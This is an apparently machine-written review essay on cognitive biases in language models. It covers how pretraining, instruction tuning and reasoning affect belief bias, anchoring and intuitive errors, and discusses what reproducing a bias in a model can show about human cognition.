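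This is good evidence that pretraining matters more than the choice of instruction data, but models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer together than models with different bases. Training randomness also had a large effect on some biases. With OLMo and Tulu-2, the three seeds gave scores of −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias (giving too much weight to bad news). Comparisons between one base model and one tuned version, like those of 2024, can therefore partly reflect chance.

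For belief bias on valid arguments, T5 averaged 0.10 after training on Flan and 0.08 after Tulu-2, while OLMo averaged −0.23 and −0.20. The sign depended on the base model, as the pretraining explanation predicts. But the original Flan-T5 had scored 0.50, so most of its bias came from something that the lower-compute training did not reproduce.

OLMo's negative scores are also hard to interpret as the opposite of belief bias. They mean that it accepted valid arguments about invented things more readily than valid arguments with believable conclusions. The original tuned OLMo was much worse at rejecting invalid arguments when they were about invented things. Both results would follow if it tended to call arguments about invented things valid, as Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment.

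The two pretrained models in this experiment also differ in much more than their data. T5 is larger than OLMo, has an encoder that reads in both directions, and learned by filling in gaps instead of predicting the next token. Any of these differences could have separated the two groups. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other groups had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. These two base models have similar designs and about 7 billion weights each, which makes data a more plausible cause. But each had only three tuned versions. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, so even a perfect division by base model would occur by chance one time in ten.

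Itzhak and colleagues recognise that the direct test would be to pretrain the same network on different corpora, but they consider it too expensive. They do not identify which features of pretraining are responsible, but suggest the mix of documents, filtering and tokenization as candidates.

### Changes between stages of training

Some developers publish a copy of their model from each stage of training, so researchers can see when a tendency appears. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed Olmo-3-7B from its base version to its final one. They studied a simple bias, the repetition of one answer when many would do, using 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They made each request 30 times, then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Their measure of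 depth is

π = DR · FR,

where DR is the share of direct answers that give the favourite and FR is the share of answers to the reworded questions that give the same one. After instruction tuning, Olmo chose the monarch butterfly in 100% of direct answers and 93% of reworded ones, so π was 0.93. Asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of reworded ones, so π was about 0.09.

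The share of requests on which the model had a strong favourite that survived rewording rose from 9.8% in the base model to 10.8% after instruction tuning and 12.6% at the end of training. Favourites that depended on the wording rose much more, from 8.0% to 25.0% and then to 38.9%. The instruction-tuned model's deepest preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for its shallowest.

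The stable preferences fit the idea that models favour probable text, since the monarch is presumably among the butterflies people write about most. However, Vo and colleagues did not count mentions in the pretraining data. Repeating an answer is also very different from misjudging an argument, so the results can only suggest how reasoning biases might develop.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* summarises the field by saying that models inherit biases from pretraining data and that alignment amplifies them. But *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct acquired a preference for harmless options mainly during preference training, and that the base model showed no sign of it. A related model whose preference data ranked reasoning instead of an assistant's behaviour did not acquire the preference. Later training can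 also weaken a bias. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that all the Salamandra models favoured the first possible answer in a prompt, but the instruction-tuned versions did so less than their base models.

Later training on the right content can remove belief bias. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) describes fine-tuning two base models, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3 8B, on syllogisms about invented things. This removed the bias, but showing the models examples in the prompt did not.

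No published study appears to have measured the classic cognitive biases at successive points within a single pretraining run. Such a study could help distinguish between explanations that trace these biases to pretraining. Belief bias should appear early if it comes from favouring probable statements, once a model assigns common statements higher probability but before it can follow an argument, and later if it comes from copying people's reasoning, when the model predicts written arguments well. The developers of Pythia and OLMo have released checkpoints from throughout pretraining, and researchers could use answer probabilities to test models that can't yet follow instructions.

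### Intuitive errors in successive GPT models

Research on whether stronger models lose their biases began with OpenAI's GPT series. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) tested about ten models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, an early version of the paper that reported that intuitive errors had disappeared in ChatGPT. They wrote 150 new problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and gave them to both the models and people. One problem asks when a cave was half full of bats if the colony doubles every day and fills the cave in 60 days. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

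| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, and most of their answers were irrelevant or wrong in other ways. Human-like errors therefore increased as models became able to understand the problems, then fell sharply. They rose and fell similarly on questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. This pattern also helps reconcile the results with those of 2024, because text-davinci-003 had some of the highest bias scores in both studies.

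Reasoning in text partly explains the fall in tempting answers. When the researchers told text-davinci-003 to use algebra, the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong fell from 80% to 29%. The share that were correct rose only to 28%, because the model often made other mistakes. But GPT-4 was still correct 88% of the time when told to give the shortest possible answer, so written reasoning can't explain most of its improvement.

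Hagendorff and colleagues doubted that size was responsible, since OpenAI had made ChatGPT by fine-tuning text-davinci-003. They suggested that the cause was better training on human feedback or exposure to similar puzzles. Exposure would weaken the result considerably. After seeing 30 solved examples, text-davinci-003 went from 0% to about 78% on problems like the bat and ball, which share a formula. Exposure is less likely to explain the results on questions with false assumptions, because those questions have little in common.

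### Belief bias in weak and strong models

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (December 2025) compared belief bias in 14 models using 160 syllogisms. The bias was below 2 percentage points in four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.9 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B at 0.8. It was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, at 46.9 points. That model was right 82.0% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 35.2% when they conflicted. More accurate models generally had less bias (rank correlation −0.565).

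The large scores are misleading, however, because the paper counts conclusions about invented things as unbelievable. Its totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments on which the paper treats logic and belief as agreeing are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 on which it treats them as conflicting. A model that rejected every argument regardless of content would be right about 78% of the first group and 26% of the second, which would look like a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting 16% of the valid arguments and about 2% of the invalid ones. Those acceptance rates alone would produce about 43 of its 46.9 points.

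The same problem can hide a bias. Gemma 3 27B scored −13.7, apparently the reverse of belief bias, but it accepted most arguments of both kinds. That tendency should have produced a score of about −25, so believable content may still have influenced the model in the usual direction.

The results for the best models are more reliable, because a model that is right at least 97% of the time in both groups has little room for bias. These models were not simply recalling familiar arguments, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to 99% of the syllogisms when the researchers replaced the nouns with invented words and changed the order of the premises. Size alone did not determine the results. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS did far better than Llama 3.3 70B, which had a bias score of 31.6.

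The study provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning, because even its step-by-step prompt required a one-word answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that written reasoning steps removed most of the content effect.

### Drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested whether reasoning also makes models more like people when the task requires gathering evidence. In their game, one of four buttons produces a red light 90% of the time, and the other three do so half the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then says which button is different.

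Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the special one. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | red) = (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375.

A green light would have lowered the chance to about 6%. The best strategy, always pressing the available button most likely to be special, succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded in about 61%, similar to the best models.

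To separate the effects of poor sampling and poor conclusions, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a player would have succeeded by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence that player had collected. The gap between this figure and 67.8% is the loss from poor sampling, and the remaining gap is the loss from poor conclusions. People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through conclusions, while models using extended reasoning lost 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through conclusions.

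In the eight models that the researchers tested at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points and the loss from poor sampling by 3.0 points. A statistical model of the choices showed that, at low effort, some language models gave too much weight to early evidence and others to recent evidence. With more reasoning, they weighed the evidence more evenly and more often chose the button it favoured. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. GPT-OSS-20B stayed with C at low effort but switched to A at high effort.

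These changes brought the models closer to people, who play close to the best strategy in this game, so becoming more human-like largely meant becoming less biased. Models trained to imitate people did not benefit in this way. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's decisions, performed near chance.

### Biases that reasoning leaves in place

Unlike problems in logic and probability, many decisions affected by bias, such as how much to spend on advertising, have no answer that a model can work out. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, for six biases in such decisions, using 30 scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. On average, reasoning models changed their answers slightly more in response to irrelevant features than comparable models that didn't reason, but the difference of 0.031 could easily be due to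 chance.

More reasoning did not reliably help either, although the experiment tested only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. The researchers asked for up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, but Claude used about 620 on average at that setting, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 regardless of the limit. DeepSeek-R1 often did not keep to the limit.

All seven models showed anchoring, with average scores between 0.11 and 0.20. Asking them to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered the score by only 0.015. This is less surprising if models use the anchor as a reasonable hint, since more thought would not make them discard it.

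The paper also reports that the other five biases mostly ran in the opposite direction to people's, most reliably for framing. The scoring may explain this. For most biases, Malberg and colleagues' formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* describes subtracting the control answer from the treatment answer, but keeps the benchmark's value of k, the factor that sets the sign. Unless the analysis corrected for this elsewhere, human-like versions of these biases would get negative scores. Anchoring could be unaffected because the benchmark scores it by distance from the anchor, so a move up towards a high anchor would be positive under both methods.

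The cross-tuning experiment is another reason for doubt, since all four combinations of base model and instruction data had positive average framing scores on the same benchmark. The finding that reasoning doesn't help is more reliable because it concerns the size of the scores, not their sign.

Other results suggest that the effect depends on the bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* notes that, among the 45 models in *The Bias is in the Details*, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than others but had no comparable advantage on other biases. In *CogBias*, prompts designed to reduce bias made models' choices much less dependent on the order of the options but slightly worsened biases of judgement such as anchoring.

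### How the explanations fare

If models copy biased people, their errors should become more human-like as they predict text better. Consistent with this, tempting wrong answers became more common up to text-davinci-003, and larger Llama 2 models committed the post hoc fallacy more often. Text-davinci-003 gave the tempting wrong answer more often than people did, but Hagendorff and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which can exaggerate a copied bias. The later fall in tempting answers requires an additional cause, such as training that rewards correct answers. This is compatible with copying, but it would mean that a finished chatbot's errors reveal little about what it learned from people.

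If models favour probable text, some bias should remain even when they reason, as McCoy and colleagues found when they tested o1 on code-breaking. The near-perfect syllogism scores seem to be evidence against any remaining belief bias, but o1's other weaknesses also seemed to have vanished until the researchers made the tasks harder. Longer arguments with unbelievable conclusions would be a better test of the strongest models.

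Explanations based on the structure of data and limited capacity predict that reasoning will help when a model knows the individual steps but can't combine them all at once. This would explain why reasoning improves performance on syllogisms, the bat colony and the four buttons. It would also explain why anchoring persists, since no series of known steps leads from a description of a company to its correct advertising budget. But the prediction only covers when reasoning helps, so it doesn't explain why a model responds to an anchor in the first place.

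Many measured biases change with the format and the scoring, as sceptics would expect. Base models seem less suggestible in chat format than in plain text, and a tendency to reject every argument can look like belief bias. Anchoring is harder for sceptics to dismiss, because it appears in models from several developers and, in Jev, even when the anchor comes from a dice roll.

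## What a reproduced bias shows about models and people

When a model trained on controlled data makes a human-like error, it is tempting to conclude that large models, and perhaps people, make the error for the same reason. That conclusion needs more than the experimental result. For a data property P and a bias B, the premises are:

1. Models trained on data with P show B, and otherwise identical models trained on data without P do not.
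2. The text that large language models learn from also has P.
3. P produces B in large models too, although they differ from the experimental ones in size, design and later training.
4. People's experience has P.
5. People learn from that experience in a similar enough way.

A claim about large models needs premises 1 to 3, and a claim about people needs 1, 4 and 5. A good training experiment establishes only premise 1. Researchers can check premises 2 and 4 by counting. Joshi and colleagues counted how often causes come before effects in the Pile, and Zhu and colleagues used existing counts of English phrases and bank debits. But nobody appears to have counted valid arguments for false conclusions, even though Bertolazzi and colleagues' explanation of belief bias depends on how common they are. Premises 3 and 5 are harder to test because they concern causes in systems that researchers can't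 retrain from scratch.

### Sufficient and necessary causes

Showing that a property of training data is enough to produce a bias does not show that the bias always comes from that property. In image recognition, for example, people shown a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant call it a cat, but most of the networks that researchers tested classified it as an elephant. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes two ways of giving networks the human preference for shape. One group of researchers trained them on pictures in which texture did not indicate what the object was. Another group only added natural distortions to the training pictures, such as blur and altered colours. Since either change was enough, neither was necessary. Someone who knew only the first result might have concluded that people rely on shape because textures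 in their surroundings are misleading.

If removing a property from a dataset makes a bias disappear, the property was necessary for the bias with that dataset and that network. In the recall experiments, for example, GPT-2 developed a U-shaped curve only with both recall demands, but Salvatore and colleagues accept that other tasks might produce the same curve.

A model's failure to reproduce human behavior is also weak evidence that a feature it lacks is necessary. Firestone discusses nine image networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The researchers who tested them concluded that networks without feedback connections (those that pass information in only one direction) are fundamentally unable to learn such relations well, and Firestone agreed that the difference from people was deep. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five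 points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

Showing that one kind of training data is sufficient for an effect can still refute the claim that another kind is necessary. Arithmetic-GPT's representations predict people's choices even though it was trained without human prose, so human prose isn't necessary for such representations.

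### From small models to large ones

A small model trained on one kind of data has few ways to acquire a bias, while a large model's corpus has many properties that could produce, strengthen or cancel it. Local structure in the training data made reasoning in steps useful to Prystawski and colleagues' models, but Olmo could also have learned to reason in steps by imitating worked solutions. The small experiment shows one possible cause, and researchers could learn how much it matters in the large model only by changing that model's own training data.

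A small model may also fail to show a bias because the test is too demanding for it. Developmental psychologists call the extra difficulties in a test, such as understanding the question or remembering the instructions, auxiliary task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of these demands on 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They tested each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way. For analogies, the model had to either write the answer or just give it a higher probability than the listed alternatives. For grammar and word prediction, they either asked the model a question about language or read its probabilities directly, as Hu and Levy had done.

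Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two versions in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers (for word prediction, they compared log-probabilities). If a small model gets 20% right when it has to write the answer and 60% when it only has to choose, its gap is 1.79. A larger model that gets 70% and 80% has a gap of 0.54. They found that the gap shrank significantly with model size for analogies, grammar and word prediction. In versions of OLMo 7B saved during training, abilities also showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

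The exception was Hagendorff and colleagues' set of problems with tempting wrong answers, such as variants of the bat-and-ball problem, where the gap did not shrink significantly. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. The small ones slightly preferred the correct answers to the tempting ones, but much more strongly preferred atypical answers that were neither. They probably had not understood the problems well enough to be tempted, so comparing only the correct and tempting answers could have made them seem to resist the bias. The absence of a bias in a small model is therefore poor evidence that its training data could not produce the bias in a larger one.

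### Two datasets, one error

Models can also make the same error after learning different things. Consider again a medical test that is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. Researchers train model A on records in which every disease affects half of those tested. They train model B on records in which every disease affects 1%, but the clinics wrote down only 10 of every 990 false alarms. When asked about a disease that affects 1% of those tested, both models put the chance of disease after a positive result at 90%, when the correct answer is about 8%.

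Model A does not use how common a disease is, because that never varied in its records. Model B has accurately learned the frequencies in its records, but the records are missing most of the false alarms. For 10,000 people, they should contain 90 true positives and 990 false alarms, but they contain 90 true positives and 10 false alarms.

The researchers can distinguish the models by asking how likely the disease is after a negative result. Model A answers 10%, which would be right for a disease that affects half of those tested. Model B correctly answers about 0.1%, because the clinics recorded every negative result. Correcting model A requires adding records of rarer and more common diseases, while correcting model B requires adding the missing false alarms.

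Researchers who skip this kind of check risk affirming the consequent. They would be arguing that if P caused the bias, models would show it, and models do show it, so P caused it. According to *Logical fallacies in animal model research*, studies have found that 25–33% of scientists accept arguments of this form.

Neuroscience has a similar case. When people listen to sentences spoken at a regular pace, their brain activity has a rhythm that matches the words, phrases and sentences. Other researchers reproduced the pattern using only representations of single words, with no sentence structure. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* warns against concluding from this that the brain doesn't represent sentences. The result shows only that the rhythm doesn't prove that it does. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin,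 2024) uses the term "alignment as explanation" fallacy for the general mistake of treating a correlation between human and model behaviour as evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Data, architecture and objective together

Premise 1 leaves out the network and the training objective, although both can affect whether a model shows the bias. Suppose a network that reads in one direction scores 0.4 for a bias after training on data with P, and changing either the data or the network reduces the score to zero. The whole effect depends on each of them, so it makes no sense to ask what share each contributed.

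Several experiments have shown this dependence. Recurrent networks did not learn in context from Chan and colleagues' bursty data, and T5 showed no primacy effect after training on free recall. Researchers vary the objective less often, but training a model to fill in hidden words weakened the reversal curse. Premise 1 should therefore be that P produces B in a particular kind of network with a particular objective. This makes premise 5 harder to defend, because people differ from the models in both respects.

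### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do when tested. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Sometimes a fairer test confirms a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim, but he still failed to learn its grammar.

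Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and gives three ways to make them fairer. First, researchers can impose human limits on the machine. Changes too small for people to notice can make a network classify a picture of a cat as a dog. When the changes had to work on networks that processed the picture through a model of the human retina, they produced dog-like features that could fool people as well. Second, researchers can impose a machine's limits on people. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People given the same list agreed with the networks more often than chance. Third, researchers can adapt the task to each participant. People's ability to recognise an object collapses suddenly when a cropped picture becomes slightly too small, and networks seemed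 not to share this pattern until researchers selected crops to suit them.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that a model's irrational answer may reflect the wording of the question or the method of testing rather than a missing ability. Likewise, some people who commit the conjunction fallacy may understand the probability rule they break.

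However, competence is harder to separate from performance for a bias than for an ability like grammar. On the resource-rational view, many biases exist because people have limited time and memory, so a test that removed those limits would also remove the biases researchers wanted to explain. Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal. Unless researchers decide in advance which difficulties are irrelevant, they can dismiss almost any unwelcome result as a matter of performance.

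### Marr's levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that researchers can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level covers how its physical parts carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it adds, so the order of the items doesn't affect the total. We can know this without knowing how the register represents numbers or whether it uses gears or electronics.

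Ku and colleagues apply Marr's levels of analysis to language models. At the computational level, they start from the training objective, as McCoy and colleagues did when they predicted that the probability of an output would affect a model's accuracy. In one of McCoy and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often.

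At the algorithmic level, errors can reveal how a system works. Models that process both images and text easily find an object that differs from the rest in one obvious way, but when they must look for a combination of features, they do worse as the number of objects grows. They also sometimes attach one object's colour to another's shape. People make similar mistakes when they must take in many objects at once, which suggests that both process the objects in parallel using shared features. At the implementation level, researchers study the network's units and change their activations to test what they do.

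Experiments that vary training data mostly provide explanations at the computational level. They specify the problem that learning has to solve and show what behaviour results, but many algorithms could produce the same behaviour. Ku and colleagues argue that departures from the ideal solution show where we need an explanation at another level. For example, Prystawski and colleagues' networks defaulted to overall frequencies instead of the uniform guesses in the theorem, so something about how they learn or represent the data must account for the difference.

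Researchers can also apply the levels to either the learning process or the finished model, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out. The two analyses can give different results, as with Arithmetic-GPT, which calculates accurately but has human-like representations. Claiming that people and the model share a learning problem is therefore different from claiming that they make decisions the same way.

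Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks make it harder to distinguish algorithm from implementation. Some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind doubt that every aspect of human behaviour can be explained by its function.

### Models as theories of cognition

Supporters of using language models to study the mind see controlled training as a test of what experience can teach. If a model with no inborn rule learns a pattern from a child's experience, that refutes the claim that a child could not learn the pattern without such a rule. Frank, who co-authored the work on task demands, and Goodman, who worked on local structure, argue that the most exciting use of AI in cognitive science is to train models on as much data as a person receives and test them with careful experiments. Griffiths and colleagues more often use methods developed for human minds to explain models,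 though their work on arithmetic also proposes a source for human biases.

Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, defend the approach but describe how it can go wrong. They name Warstadt and Bowman (*What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us about Human Language Acquisition*) as fellow advocates. One difficulty is that most language models are trained on far more text than any child hears, while children also learn through several senses. A model that learns something from trillions of tokens therefore doesn't show that a child could. The experiments on reasoning biases have a different weakness, because their training data, such as equations or lists of random nouns, is unlike what people grow up with.

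Shah and Varma warn mainly about linking hypotheses, assumptions about how a model's output corresponds to something measured in people. For example, researchers often assume that people read a word more slowly when a model assigns it a lower probability. This assumption works fairly well in general, but it underestimates how much people slow down when a sentence turns out to have a different structure from the one they expected. The regression that connects Arithmetic-GPT's activations to human choices is also a linking hypothesis, and a flexible one. Shah and Varma recommend testing each human-like effect in several experiments and checking whether a model's scores on different tests correlate as people's do.

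van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, reject the idea that existing AI systems are models of human thought. They imagine an engineer with perfect data on human behaviour and any learning method, and prove that the task of finding an algorithm that behaves even roughly like people is NP-hard. Under a standard assumption, this means that no practical method can solve the problem in general as situations become more complex. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only in undemanding tests. They extend the argument from whole minds to broad capacities such as reasoning and language.

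The proof undermines the experiments on biases less than this conclusion suggests. Particular cases of an NP-hard problem can be much easier than the general problem, so the regularities in real human behaviour might make that behaviour easier to learn. Most of these experiments also try to reproduce only one pattern of errors on one kind of task, not a general capacity for reasoning.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue, independently of the proof, that behaviour doesn't identify the process behind it. Many procedures can sort a list, and each can run on many kinds of machine, so a sorted list isn't enough to tell which procedure or machine produced it. With ten possible algorithms and five possible implementations of each, 50 explanations would fit the same behaviour. They use the term "makeism" for the belief that building a cognitive system is enough to explain it. But they accept simulations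 that show how something could happen, and a careful sufficiency claim based on a training experiment is also a claim about how something could happen.

Researchers disagree more sharply about prediction. Shah and Varma hold that prediction matters more than explanation when applying these models to human behaviour. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest criticise AI research for a history of confusing artefacts with theories of cognition. In a press release about their work, Radboud University quotes a comparison with tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood their cause. The comparison is a fair objection to treating a close fit with human choices as an explanation. It applies less well to controlled training, in which researchers change a possible cause and observe the effect, although they observe it in a model and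 not in people.

Training on human text also makes it hard to tell whether a model resembles people because they share principles or because it imitates them. In January 2026, The Brown Daily Herald, in *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, reported on an experiment in which people and language models learned the meaning of an invented adjective by guessing which coloured shapes it described and being told whether they were right. As they learned, the language models' successes and mistakes resembled people's more closely than other computational models' did. David Badre, a cognitive scientist at Brown who was not involved, thought this suggested similar underlying computations. Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher there who was also not involved, pointed out that training models to predict human language rewards them for mimicking human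 thought.

Training a model on invented data can remove most of the opportunity for imitation, but it can't show that people acquire a bias in the same way. To show that, researchers also have to change people's experience. Dasgupta and colleagues varied the inference problems that people practised, and this changed which information they neglected. In Forsgren and colleagues' test of decision by sampling, 60 choices between gambles had no such effect. A lifetime of handling money might still have one, but experimenters can't control experience over a lifetime.
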